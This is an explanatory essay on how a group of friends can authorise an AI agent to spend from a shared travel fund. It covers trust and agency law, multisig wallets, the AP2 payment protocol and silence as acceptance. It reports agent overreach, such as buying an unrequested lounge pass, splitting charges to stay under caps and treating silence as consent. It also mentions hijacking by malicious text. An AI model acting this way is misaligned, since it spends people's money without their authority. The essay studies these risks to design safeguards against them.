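Trustees manage property for someone else's benefit. In English private trusts, they must normally all agree unless the trust document provides otherwise, while trustees of charities can generally act by majority. The Uniform Trust Code (2000), which many US states have adopted, lets a majority decide when the trustees can't all agree.

Section 703 of the code also lets the remaining trustees act without one who is temporarily unavailable, for example through illness, if prompt action is necessary to achieve the trust's purposes or to avoid injury to its property. If Tom is on a mountain without a signal, a similar rule would let his friends act only if the matter couldn't wait for him to come down. A cheap rate that ends tonight is a doubtful case, since the group would lose a bargain but nothing it already has would be damaged.

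Sections 744 to 747 of the German Civil Code set graded rules for people who simply own a thing together. Suppose the friends own a kayak in equal shares. They manage it together, but Jonas may patch a hole without asking anyone, because any co-owner may take steps necessary to preserve the thing. A majority, counted by the size of their shares, can decide on proper use and upkeep, such as where to store the kayak, but it can't impose a substantial alteration. All four must join in selling the kayak, though each friend can sell their own share alone.

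The exception for preservation would be useful to an agent, within limits. Extending a free hold keeps the house available and puts no money at risk. Paying the €840 balance to save the €360 deposit is also preservation, but it more than doubles what the friends could lose, so they should decide in advance whether the agent may do that.

### Wallets that need several signatures

Holders of cryptocurrency have built approval rules into software. An ordinary wallet has one private key, a secret number that its owner uses to sign payments. A multi-signature wallet has *n* keys and pays only when *m* of them have signed, so lawyers' "any three jointly" becomes a 3-of-4 wallet. Safe, a widely used program for such wallets on the Ethereum network, works like this:

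1. The friends create the wallet, register one address for each of them as an owner, and set the threshold at three.
2. Someone drafts a payment with a recipient, an amount and a serial number. The agent can do this, because a draft moves no money.
3. Software condenses those details into a short code, and each owner who approves signs the code with her private key.
4. Anyone can then submit the payment with its signatures.
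5. The wallet program works out the code again and checks that the signatures come from three different owners. If somebody has changed €1,200 to €1,400, the code changes and the signatures no longer match.
6. The program pays and raises the serial number by one, so nobody can use the same signatures for a second payment.

An *m*-of-*n* wallet survives the loss of up to *n* − *m* keys or the theft of up to *m* − 1. A 3-of-4 wallet still works if Tom loses his phone, and a thief needs three keys to empty it. A 4-of-4 wallet is harder to rob, but losing one key locks up the money permanently. The software makes no exception for an unavailable owner unless the owners added one beforehand.

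Safe has an optional allowance module that lets a group make small purchases without collecting three signatures each time. The owners switch it on with their usual three signatures, then name an address that may spend up to a set amount of a particular currency. They can also let the allowance renew after a set period. The friends could let the agent's own key spend the equivalent of €50 a week on groceries. Payments through a module skip the three-signature check, so a badly written module could let somebody drain the whole wallet.

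A plain 3-of-4 wallet also needs only three signatures to change the owners or the threshold, so it doesn't suit friends who want everyone to consent to such changes. Three friends could remove Petra as an owner and spend her share, which the Partnership Act would not let a majority of partners do by default.

People can also give valid signatures for something they have misunderstood. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page its staff used to approve transfers. The page showed a routine payment, but the signers were approving a change that handed over control of the wallet. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because all the signers relied on the same false display. Four friends who approve a house based on one summary from their agent are vulnerable in a similar way.

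### Where the rules agree

Here is what one instruction from Ines would do under each arrangement, if the other three stayed silent.

| Who holds the money | What happens to the €1,200 | What the other three can do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint account, any holder signs | The bank pays. | Settle with Ines, and ask the bank for a stricter mandate |
| Joint account, all holders sign | The bank must not pay. | Claim their shares from the bank if it pays anyway |
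| Partnership that rents houses in the usual way of business | The firm owes the owner the money, unless she knew that Ines lacked authority. | Outvote Ines on the next house |
| English private trust | Ines has no power to spend the trust's money alone. | Refuse to join in the payment |
| 3-of-4 wallet | The payment waits for two more signatures. | Sign or do nothing |

By default, partnership law and the German rules for co-owners treat everyday acts differently from exceptional ones, and people can set up some joint accounts and wallets to do the same. The distinction depends on the kind of business in partnership law, and on how much a decision changes the co-owned property in the German rules. For accounts that need a second signature only for large payments, and for wallets with an allowance, it depends on the amount, which software can check without knowing what a purchase is for.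 An agent can learn a household's usual shopping from past orders, but friends on their first holiday together have no such history, so they need a list of permitted purchases or a spending limit.

The law also protects outsiders who reasonably rely on appearances. English law calls this apparent authority, which arises when someone gives an outsider reason to think that an agent may act for them. But in the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt held that an outsider can't rely on apparent authority after failing to make the inquiries that a reasonable person would have made. Similarly, under section 8 of the Partnership Act, a restriction on one partner's powers binds only outsiders who have notice of it. So if the agent tells the owner in its first message that a booking needs confirmation from three more people, she has little ground for claiming that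 Ines's "book it" was enough.

People who share money choose the rule for spending it, or accept a default, before any dispute arises. Cyprus Mail's *Banks are obliged to act on the terms agreed with clients* (2023) applies this to separating couples. The bank must follow the account agreement regardless of where the money came from, and the spouses must settle their dispute themselves or in court.

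### How far an agent resembles a bank

*Philipp* also shows how little judgment a bank usually exercises. Criminals tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000 from her account to the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed both. The Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse. When a customer gives a clear and valid instruction, the bank must pay promptly, and "the wisdom or risks" of the payment are not its concern.

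A bank has to take more care when an instruction is unclear, and if the ambiguity is obvious and there is time, it may have to ask what the customer meant before acting. In a case from the 1920s, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have checked with him. The House of Lords reversed that decision on the facts but did not doubt that banks have this duty of care. Ines's "book it", sent under two different rates, is similarly unclear, so an agent that simply chose the cheaper rate would not meet the standard of a careful banker.

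Such cases are rare for a bank because customers give instructions through forms and apps that leave little to interpret. An agent in a group chat has to interpret nearly everything. If Jonas writes "looks lovely", he may be approving the booking or admiring the kitchen. A bank also receives the payee and the amount from the customer, while an agent often chooses both and then judges whether the members have agreed to its choice. That is a reason to keep the signature check in the bank's systems or the wallet, outside the model that reads the chat. The friends can make approvals less ambiguous by using a button that states the house, the dates and the price.

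When one person gives payment instructions on another's behalf, including one holder of an either-to-sign account, a bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an attempt to defraud the customer. Unease isn't enough, according to propositions a lower court accepted in a case the Supreme Court reviews, and judges have pointed to the vast number of payments banks process each day. That reason doesn't apply to a group's agent, which might make five payments a month. If a question takes €2 worth of attention, the agent can reasonably ask whether Petra really agreed, even when its grounds for doubt are much weaker than a suspicion of fraud.

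The bigger difficulty is that friends who share a fund rarely sign anything like a mandate. An agent that copied the default for joint accounts would let any of them spend everything. That default is defensible at a bank, where the holders have accepted the account's terms and can ask for stricter ones, but friends who say nothing in a chat haven't accepted it. For people who have agreed on nothing, the unanimity rule for English private trustees, together with the co-owner's power to preserve what the group already has, is a better starting point. The unanimity rule will block some bookings that everyone would have liked, which gives the friends a reason to choose their own rule.

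Partnership law usually won't supply a rule either. The Partnership Act covers people who carry on a business in common with a view of profit, and owning something together doesn't make them partners. Friends on holiday aren't in business, though they might be if they let the house to strangers in weeks they aren't using it. In most US states, people can form a partnership without intending to. German law is broader, because section 705 of the Civil Code allows a partnership for any common purpose, which can include a shared trip. Unless the partners agree otherwise, they must manage the partnership together.

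Often the group has no shared account. The agent pays with Ines's saved card, and she asks the others for €300 each afterwards. Ines is the bank's only customer in this payment and the instruction is valid, so the bank has no reason to look for Petra's approval. Only the agent can check for it before the money leaves. If it doesn't, Ines and Petra have to settle between themselves what Petra owes.

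## Appointing a delegate and setting spending limits in advance

Four friends who all have to approve the house won't want to vote on ferry tickets too, so they can name a delegate or set a standing spending limit. A delegate sees each purchase before approving it, but under a standing limit the friends approve purchases that none of them has seen, so they need to word the limit more tightly.

They can also combine the two. The agent could buy anything under €20 by itself, ask Ines about purchases up to €100, and ask all four about the rest. Some account mandates use similar tiers.

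### What a usable delegation contains

Suppose the friends want Ines to handle everything except the house. All four could approve this text in the chat:

> Ines may approve ferry tickets, a hire car and activities for our July holiday, but not accommodation. No purchase may cost more than €100, and the total may not exceed €300. Each purchase must be fully refundable to the travel fund for at least seven days. This permission ends on July 17. Any of us can suspend it by telling the agent, and all four of us must agree to restart it.

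The agent should tie Ines's name to her account, because anyone in the chat may be able to change their display name to "Ines".

Everyone whose money Ines can spend has to agree. If Petra doesn't, the other three can still let Ines spend their shares, but the agent must not spend Petra's money.

The list should name kinds of purchase the agent can recognise. "Ferry tickets" is clear, but "activities" could include a spa day or a wine tasting. If the agent can't tell whether the list covers a purchase, it should ask everyone for approval.

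The two caps limit each friend's share to €25 for any one purchase and €75 for all purchases together. On the earlier figures, asking everyone about a purchase is worthwhile only when each friend's share is more than €40.

The term "refundable" should come with a date, because the right to a refund expires. Ines's approval of a refundable booking should last only until that date. Before then, the agent has to ask for approval from whoever would have had to approve the booking if it were nonrefundable.

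Without an end date, the delegation would still apply when the friends plan next summer's trip, perhaps with a fifth person who never agreed to it. Suspending the delegation stops new purchases but doesn't cancel existing bookings. The agent has to check for a suspension just before it pays.

If Ines asks for a boat trip and then approves it herself, nobody else has looked at it. The friends may want to add a term naming Jonas to approve whatever Ines requests, which would mean he answers one question each time.

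### Why Ines isn't a delegate yet

Agency law covers when one person's act binds another. A person has *actual authority* when the one she acts for has given her good reason, through his words or conduct, to believe that he wants her to take that action. This is roughly the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American law.

When Ines wrote "book it", she showed what she wanted, but authority over Jonas's €300 has to come from something Jonas said or did. He paid into a travel fund, which suggests that he wants a holiday. He hasn't suggested that Ines may choose the house or the rate, and she doesn't gain that authority by writing first.

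The case would be harder if Ines had booked the last three holidays from the same fund without complaint, since a court might infer consent from that, as it can among business partners. The agent should still ask, because it can get an actual answer before it pays, while a court has to decide afterwards who bears a loss and may have only past behaviour to go on.

Apparent authority, which protects outsiders, also has to come from the person being bound. In the English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a property company's board let one director act as managing director without appointing him. He hired architects, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay them because the board had let him appear to have the post. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a manager falsely claimed that his company had approved a three-year ship charter. The House of Lords held that the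 company wasn't bound, because the manager couldn't create authority by claiming to have it.

So if Ines tells the owner of the house that everyone has agreed, her claim alone doesn't bind Jonas, Petra or Tom. If those three have watched her negotiate for the group for weeks and joined in the conversation, the owner has a better argument that they are bound.

The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it, not as an agent in the legal sense. All four friends put the AI agent in their chat and connected it to their fund, so the owner could argue that they had presented its messages as their own, even though none of them had appointed Ines.

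If the friends revoke Ines's delegation, her actual authority ends once they tell her, but her apparent authority can continue until outsiders have reason to know that it has ended. If the ferry company has been taking bookings from her for the group, the friends should also tell the company and remove the fund's card from her account there.

### One trip, several charges

A cap on each purchase doesn't limit the number of purchases. The payments news site PYMNTS gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can choose a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges without getting approval for each choice.

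Here is how Ines's delegation works if the agent checks only the €100 cap, and what changes if it also keeps a running total.

| Charge | Amount | Under €100? | Running total | Within €300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry tickets | €96 | Yes | €96 | Yes |
| Hire car, first payment | €95 | Yes | €191 | Yes |
| Hire car, second payment | €95 | Yes | €286 | Yes |
| Boat trip | €88 | Yes | €374 | No |

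With only the first cap, the friends spend €374 and the agent never has to ask all four. With the running total, the agent stops before the boat trip.

The running total still allows the hire car. It cost €190 and should have gone to all four friends for approval, but the rental firm took the money in two payments. The agent therefore also has to add up the charges for each booking, including what the group still owes, and compare that total with the €100 cap. A boat trip with a €40 deposit and €160 due on the quay counts as €200 from the day the agent books it.

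A limit on total spending works only if every payment is counted against it in one place. If the agent pays for the ferry through one wallet and the car through another, each wallet records only part of the spending. EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, published a draft framework for agent payments and invited comments until September 30, 2026. EMVCo says that for cumulative budgets and recurring purchases, the companies handling a payment may need access to a shared record of what the consumer has authorised. It proposes "Intent Services" through which they could register, look up and update that record.

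### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, is one way to let a seller or wallet check such limits. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google then gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and released version 0.2, which lets agents pay in the user's absence. Groups within the alliance are now developing the standards further, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group.

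The protocol relies on signed mandates, which are unrelated to the account mandate a bank holds. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds. A *checkout mandate* shows the seller what the user agreed to buy. A *payment mandate* shows the wallet, the card network and the seller's payment processor that the user agreed to pay for it. Either can be *closed*, for one exact purchase, or *open*, for any purchase that meets certain conditions.

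If Ines is there to approve the purchase, it goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket. The seller sends back a signed record of the checkout, with the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the seller's record, the kind of short code that owners of a multi-signature wallet sign.
3. The agent passes the drafts to a *trusted surface*, such as a wallet app. This must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved. It shows Ines the purchase, checks that she is there, for example by fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
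4. The wallet verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The seller compares the checkout mandate with its own current record and starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.
6. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

The hash ties the money to one offer. If the seller raises the price or changes the dates after Ines has signed, the hashes no longer match and the seller's check fails.

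When the user won't be present for a purchase, she approves open mandates that set its conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they are available, for no more than $1,000. The trusted surface signs these conditions together with the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them. When the agent finds a match, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents both the open and closed versions. The seller and the wallet then check each condition.

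The agent may not use a mandate for a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, unless the mandate allows repeat payments. Without this rule, the agent could book two houses with one mandate. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The sample open mandates in its documentation last one hour.

AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker because it assumes nobody can reliably stop malicious text from hijacking one. A hijacked agent could still choose a poor ferry for Ines, but the checks should stop it from spending more than she allowed.

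### Fitting the friends' delegation into a mandate

Some of the terms in Ines's delegation have a ready-made condition in version 0.2, and others don't.

| Term | What AP2 offers | What the group still has to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed Ines | One user's signature | The consent of the other three |
| Kinds of purchase | Lists of allowed sellers and items | General categories such as "activities" |
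| €100 per purchase | A range for each payment | Purchases split into several payments |
| €300 in total | A budget that counts each approved payment | Payments outside this mandate, and balances due later |
| Refundable only | No condition of its own | Reading the seller's refund terms |
| Ends on July 17 | An expiry time and a window for payment dates | Nothing further |
| Suspension by any member | Advice to give the user a way to manage active mandates | Letting Petra stop a mandate that Ines signed |

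The budget covers the whole life of a mandate and doesn't reset, so a household that wants to spend up to €50 a week, in as many orders as it likes, would need a new mandate every week. Refunds aren't added back to the budget either, so a refunded €90 ferry ticket would still use up €90 of Ines's €300.

Developers should check the units too. The documentation defines the cap per payment in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and its example budget is 1000.00. Someone who confused cents with euros could turn a €100 cap into €1 or €10,000.

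The first row of the table shows the main difficulty for a group. AP2 defines the user as "the human initiating the task and providing financial authority". Ines started the task, but all four friends provide the money, so the two parts of that definition describe different sets of people. Both the June 2026 specification and the August documentation have one user sign, and none of the conditions they define requires a second member's signature.

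A developer could add a group condition to AP2, which allows new conditions if each has a unique name, a data format and a procedure for checking it. The condition could list the four friends' public keys, specify how many must sign, and require that many signatures on the hash of the seller's record. The closed mandate would need a place for those signatures, which might also require a new type of mandate.

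Such a condition would work only with sellers and wallets that had adopted it, because AP2 tells them to treat any unknown condition as failed. That failure may not stop the purchase, because the seller may respond by asking the user to approve the exact purchase directly. Ines would then see the house on her phone and pay for it with her fingerprint, and nobody would check for the other three signatures. She could also sign a new mandate that left the condition out.

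The friends would be better protected if all four approvals were checked before the mandate was signed. In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate after getting the user's consent on its own trusted surface. That company could refuse to sign until it had collected all four approvals there. This would need no change to the protocol, because the seller would still receive an ordinary mandate. However, the seller would have to trust that the company had asked everyone, and AP2 doesn't describe this arrangement for groups. The wallet that holds the travel fund could apply the same rule before releasing a payment token.

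### Controls from card networks

Visa's payment service in ChatGPT is also designed around one cardholder. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that it comes with spending limits, required approval steps and a restriction to approved merchants. These controls are similar to the ready-made conditions in AP2. If Ines linked her card, she could set a €300 limit for the trip, but the limit would protect her and not the friends who repay her.

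Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent records what a consumer authorised. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*, it links the consumer's identity, their instructions and the agent's action in a tamper-resistant log. When the consumer is absent, it gives the seller enough information to judge whether to ask for another confirmation.

The Legal Context Protocol records what the seller offered and what the agent accepted, and blocks expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, PYMNTS reports. With a non-refundable €1,200 house booking, the agent would have to stop for approval, and the record would include the cancellation terms. The friends would still have to decide whose sign-off counts.

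All three are mainly built to show that a customer authorised a purchase. That matters to sellers. According to PYMNTS, some of them, including Target, already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. For Petra, it may matter just as much that the customer on record is Ines.

### When people write their own limits

Limits protect people only if people use them to decide something in advance, and they may avoid deciding much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which the agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody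 had asked for.

Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action themselves. For another 44, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The remaining 35 set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

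People with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those with the model's help. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between people with rules and those with the model's help was no longer reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

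Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 rules about money. They then approved most of what the agent asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under rules, 133 had a participant's approval, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Two of the actions were small purchases that the task didn't call for:

| Purchase | Approved when people decided every action | Approved when a model screened first | Approved when people had chosen "ask" |
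|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The last column excludes people whose rule already allowed or blocked spending. Excluding those who chose "never" probably raises that column's approval rates, but it doesn't explain the overall result, which includes everyone's outcomes.

Approval fatigue, the habit of saying yes after too many questions, doesn't explain the difference well, because the people who answered all 18 questions approved the least overreach. Those with rules saw 10.9 questions on average. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. In 56 cases, a person's rule led the agent to ask about an action that the person had earlier said it should never take, and the person approved it in 24 of them.

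The rules reduced the number of questions but did not reliably reduce the total time, because writing the rules also took time. All three groups felt highly in control.

This result may not hold for real spending limits. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation with no money at stake. The rules had no amounts, sellers or expiry dates, so "allow spending" covered both the airport ride the task required and the lounge pass. Yan suggests that people may have chosen "ask" because the categories were too broad. People may also have welcomed some of the overreach, since all 31 people whose rule led the agent to ask about a call to the airport approved it. Extra people joined the rules group after the first random assignment, but the gap was similar, at 25 points, among those recruited earlier.

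### What this means for a group's limits

A rule that only tells the agent to "ask" the group doesn't specify whom to ask or how many people must approve. Suppose each of the four friends would approve the lounge pass with the 61% probability in the table, independently of the others. If the agent asks all of them and accepts any one yes, it buys the pass about 98% of the time. If it needs all four to approve, it buys the pass about 14% of the time. The friends therefore need to specify which approvals the agent needs.

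Spending caps alone wouldn't have stopped the purchase of the insurance or the lounge pass, since both cost far less than Ines's €100 cap, and both could be refundable. Her delegation would stop them because it permits only ferry tickets, a hire car and activities, though an agent might argue that an hour in a lounge is an activity.

Narrower permissions may make people more willing to settle things in advance. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested ConLeash, software that offers permissions limited to, for example, one folder or one recipient. The 16 participants gave lasting permissions of this kind 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones in a standard interface, and 15 preferred ConLeash. The study measured how often people accept narrow rules for tasks such as searching files and sending email. It doesn't show that four friends would write good rules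 about money, though "ferry tickets up to €100 until July 17" is narrow in the same way.

Yan proposes that an agent watch for repeated approvals and suggest a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If Ines has approved the same weekly grocery order six times, the agent could offer to stop asking about it. Payment companies expect to make similar offers. Ortutay and Sweet report that Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, described a customer who approves purchases a thousand times until the agent says, "Do you want me to just not check?"

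Ines can't accept that offer for the whole group. The agent should ask all four members to agree to the proposed limit, including the sellers, the amount and the end date, and keep asking Ines until they do.

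## Treating silence as approval

Jonas, Petra and Tom still haven't answered, so the agent posts in the chat, "I'll book tonight unless someone objects." The house had required people's approval, but now the booking will go ahead unless somebody objects. The agent will count all three as having agreed, even though they may not have looked at their phones.

Tacit approval of this kind saves a lot of time. Suppose, as before, that each of the three friends has a 5% chance of objecting, and that a quarter of messages in a busy chat go unseen. Friends who see the message answer 70% of the time if they agree and 90% of the time if they object. A single message then gets a yes from all three only 12% of the time. If silence counts as a yes, the agent can book 90% of the time, but about one in twenty of those bookings will spend the money of a friend who would have objected.

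The agent's message is also badly worded. "Tonight" could mean eight o'clock or midnight, and the agent hasn't said which of the two rates it will pay. Those faults are easy to fix. The bigger problem is that nobody in the group has agreed that silence counts as approval.

### What the law makes of silence

By default, contract law does not treat silence as acceptance. The best-known English case is *Felthouse v Bindley*, decided by the Court of Common Pleas in 1862. Paul Felthouse, a London builder, wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John. He thought they had agreed on £30, but John thought the price was 30 guineas (£31 10s). In a letter, the uncle offered to split the difference and added, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine".

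John never replied, but he told his auctioneer, Bindley, to keep the horse out of a sale of his farming stock. Bindley forgot and sold it to someone else for £33. The uncle sued Bindley and lost. Mr Justice Willes held that the uncle had "no right to impose" a sale that John could escape only by writing back. The judge accepted that John had wanted his uncle to have the horse at the price offered, but John had never told him so, and the uncle therefore didn't own it.

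Petra is in John's position. If she does nothing tonight, she buys a quarter of a holiday.

Later authorities explain why silence is weak evidence of approval. In *Allied Marine Ltd v Vale do Rio Doce SA (The Leonidas D)* (1985), a dispute about a dormant arbitration, Lord Justice Robert Goff found it "difficult to imagine how silence and inaction can be anything but equivocal". In *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, a section of his American treatise on contracts, Williston points out that people stay silent for many reasons, so their silence remains ambiguous even if the person making the offer says that no reply will mean yes.

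The United Nations convention on international sales of goods, which mainly covers trade between businesses, has the same default. Under Article 18(1), silence or inactivity "does not in itself amount to acceptance" (text from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission). The words "in itself" leave room for exceptions. *Acceptance of an Offer* (Butler and Mueller, 2016) mentions an established practice between the parties. Trans-Lex, an online collection of trade-law principles, adds a long-standing business relationship or a trade custom that requires people to reject what they don't want.

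American law sets out its exceptions in section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) summarises. Silence can amount to acceptance in three situations:

- Someone takes services that they could have refused, knowing that the provider expects payment.
- The offer says that no reply is needed, and the silent person intends to accept.
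- Because of previous dealings, it is reasonable to expect the person to speak up if they don't want the offer.

The second exception would have helped the Felthouses, but it is of little use to an agent, which can't tell what Petra intends. The third could cover a regular purchase. If the friends have played tennis every Friday for a year, and the agent has always announced the court booking a day ahead, a friend who wants to skip a week should say so. The friends have no such history with a house they are renting for the first time.

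A person can also decide in advance what their own silence will mean. In the Court of Appeal case *Re Selectmove Ltd* (1993), a company offered to pay its tax arrears at £1,000 a month. The tax collector said he would need his superiors' approval and would contact the company if the proposal was unacceptable. Nearly three months later, the company received a demand for all the arrears.

Lord Justice Peter Gibson reasoned that someone who says their silence will mean acceptance undertakes to speak if they disagree. He saw no reason in principle why silence shouldn't bind them, but he left the point open. The company lost anyway, partly because the collector had no authority to accept the offer and so couldn't bind the tax authority by staying silent.

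If Petra writes "if you don't hear from me by six on Friday, count me in", the agent has good grounds for treating her silence as a yes, but a message from Ines saying "Petra would have said something by now" gives it no such grounds.

Consumer law is stricter with sellers. Under Article 27 of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers don't have to pay for goods or services that a trader supplies unasked, and their failure to respond isn't consent. Under Article 22, consumers can reclaim an additional payment that a trader obtained through a default they had to reject, such as a pre-ticked box. These articles don't govern what Petra owes Ines, but the agent should know them when it deals with a professional landlord. If the landlord writes that he has added a €60 cleaning package and the friends should tell him if they don't want it, their silence doesn't oblige them to pay.

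### Groups that let silence count

Some organisations routinely treat silence as approval because their members agreed to do so beforehand. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, calls this "lazy consensus". A contributor announces a change on the project's mailing list and goes ahead if nobody objects within a set period, usually 72 hours. The foundation chose that period to allow for time zones and people's commitments outside Apache.

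According to *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010), many projects use lazy consensus, which treats silence as approval, for routine, reversible decisions. In some of them, contributors make the change first and undo it if someone objects. But a software release is hard to take back, so it needs at least three explicit yes votes, and even the release manager must vote to be counted as a yes. The Apache foundation's guide for new projects also lists silence "misread as agreement" among common mistakes, because silence may hide confusion or apathy.

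Diplomats call the same device a silence procedure. Under the rules of procedure of the Council of the European Union (2024), a text passes at the deadline unless a member state objects. The Council may use this procedure only for a fixed list of purposes, such as answering written questions from members of the European Parliament or appointing people to two advisory committees. In both cases, the member states' ambassadors must examine the draft first. For most uses, the deadline is normally three working days. One notice in the Council's *Simplified written procedure* (2025) gives an email address for objections and a closing time of 16:00 on June 4, a week after the ambassadors had seen the drafts.

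The UN General Assembly adopted a silence procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped it from meeting. Its *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020) gave members at least 72 hours to object, and the arrangement would lapse at the end of May unless the Assembly extended it. Its *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) required a letter with the full text, any available information on costs, and the exact deadline for objections. If a member objected, the president could send the draft back for more talks, and a revised version needed a new round of silence.

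In June 2020 the president of the UN General Assembly proposed a way to hold votes while the Assembly couldn't meet. The president put the proposal itself under the silence procedure, so it would pass unless a member objected by 10 a.m. on June 19. At least one member objected, and members learned by letter that the proposal hadn't passed.

Lido, a service for people who invest in the cryptocurrency ether, has an online treasury controlled by holders of its LDO token. Its Easy Track system treats silence as approval for routine, uncontentious payments. A payment passes unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO tokens object within 72 hours. *LIP-3*, the proposal that introduced the system, lets Lido change this period, but not to less than 48 hours. According to Lido's *Easy Track guide*, holders can still object after the 72 hours until somebody carries out the payment.

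Cryptocurrency payments can't be reversed, so Lido protects holders who stay silent by limiting which payments can pass. Only authorised committees can start a payment. *Update Easy Track setup for Liquidity Observation Lab to align with EGG* describes an arrangement that lets one committee send up to $8 million in six months, and only to its own wallet.

| | How members hear | Time to object | Effect of an objection | Protection if nobody objects |
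|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache projects | Message on the mailing list | Usually 72 hours | Discussion, and contributors may undo the change | Members can reverse routine changes |
| EU Council | Text sent to each member state | Normally three working days | Stops adoption | Fixed list of uses, and prior review for some |
| UN General Assembly in 2020 | Letter with the full text | At least 72 hours | Stops adoption | An end date for the procedure, which members had to renew |
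| Lido's Easy Track | Public motion | 72 hours, or longer until payment | Stops the payment once holders of 0.5% have objected | Caps, approved recipients and authorised committees |

None of these organisations would accept "tonight" as a deadline for a routine matter, let alone an irreversible one. The friends can respond faster than 193 governments, but Tom could easily be on a long flight and miss the deadline.

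A waiting period can also give people time to leave. Some blockchain treasuries force a delay, called a *timelock*, between a decision and its execution. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, the documentation for a widely used software library, recommends this because it lets people who disagree withdraw before the decision takes effect. Lido's dual governance system gives a similar power to investors who hold no LDO tokens. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* reports that they can delay a proposal by at least five days if holders of 1% of the invested ether object. For the friends, the equivalent would be letting Petra withdraw her €300 from the fund before the agent books.

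Allowing late objections means someone can wait until the last moment to block a harmless proposal. Lido acknowledged this in *Moving To Two-Phase Voting* when it added a final phase to its ordinary votes in which holders can only object, but judged it less dangerous than a harmful proposal passing suddenly. The same is true of the non-refundable house, since an objector could lose far more than each willing friend could gain.

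### What a silent friend probably thinks

Silence does carry some information. On the figures above, an objector stays silent if she misses the message (25%) or sees it and doesn't answer (10% of the remaining 75%), which makes 32.5%. A friend who agrees stays silent 25% + 0.30 × 75% = 47.5% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a silent friend objects:

$$P(\text{objects} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.325}{0.05 \times 0.325 + 0.95 \times 0.475} \approx 3.5\%$$

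Silence has lowered the chance of an objection from 5% to 3.5%. On a €300 share, that leaves an expected loss of about €10, while another message takes attention worth €2. If all three friends are silent, the chance that at least one objects is about 10%.

If Petra were as likely to see and answer a second message as the first, it would catch 67.5% of objections and save about €7 of the €10. For three silent friends, the agent would spend €6 to save €21. Waiting for the answers can cost more than this, because another group might take the house. On the earlier figures for that risk, a second round is worthwhile only if the answers come within about 18 hours, unless the owner agrees to a hold.

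The result depends heavily on why people don't answer, as the table shows.

| What the agent knows or assumes about a silent friend | Chance that she objects | Expected loss on €300 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the figures above | 3.5% | €10.40 |
| The app shows the message as unread | 5.0% | €15.00 |
| The app shows the message as read | 1.7% | €5.20 |
| Objectors who see the message answer only half the time | 6.5% | €19.40 |
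| Every objector who sees it answers, and nobody else does | 1.3% | €3.90 |

If Petra hasn't read the message, her silence is no evidence of what she wants, so her chance of objecting stays at 5%. About three quarters of silent objectors haven't read the message, so a private message or a phone call is more useful than posting in the same chat again.

The fourth row is the most worrying. The 90% answer rate assumes that people who object are more likely to answer than people who agree. That is plausible when the objection is a clash of dates, but Petra may find it hard to write "I can't afford this" in front of three friends. If objectors are less likely to answer than the others, silence is evidence of objection.

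The last row is the best case for "unless someone objects", since only objectors need to reply. Even then, the expected loss is €3.90 for each silent friend, because some of them never saw the message, and careful wording can't change that.

### What studies of defaults say about silence

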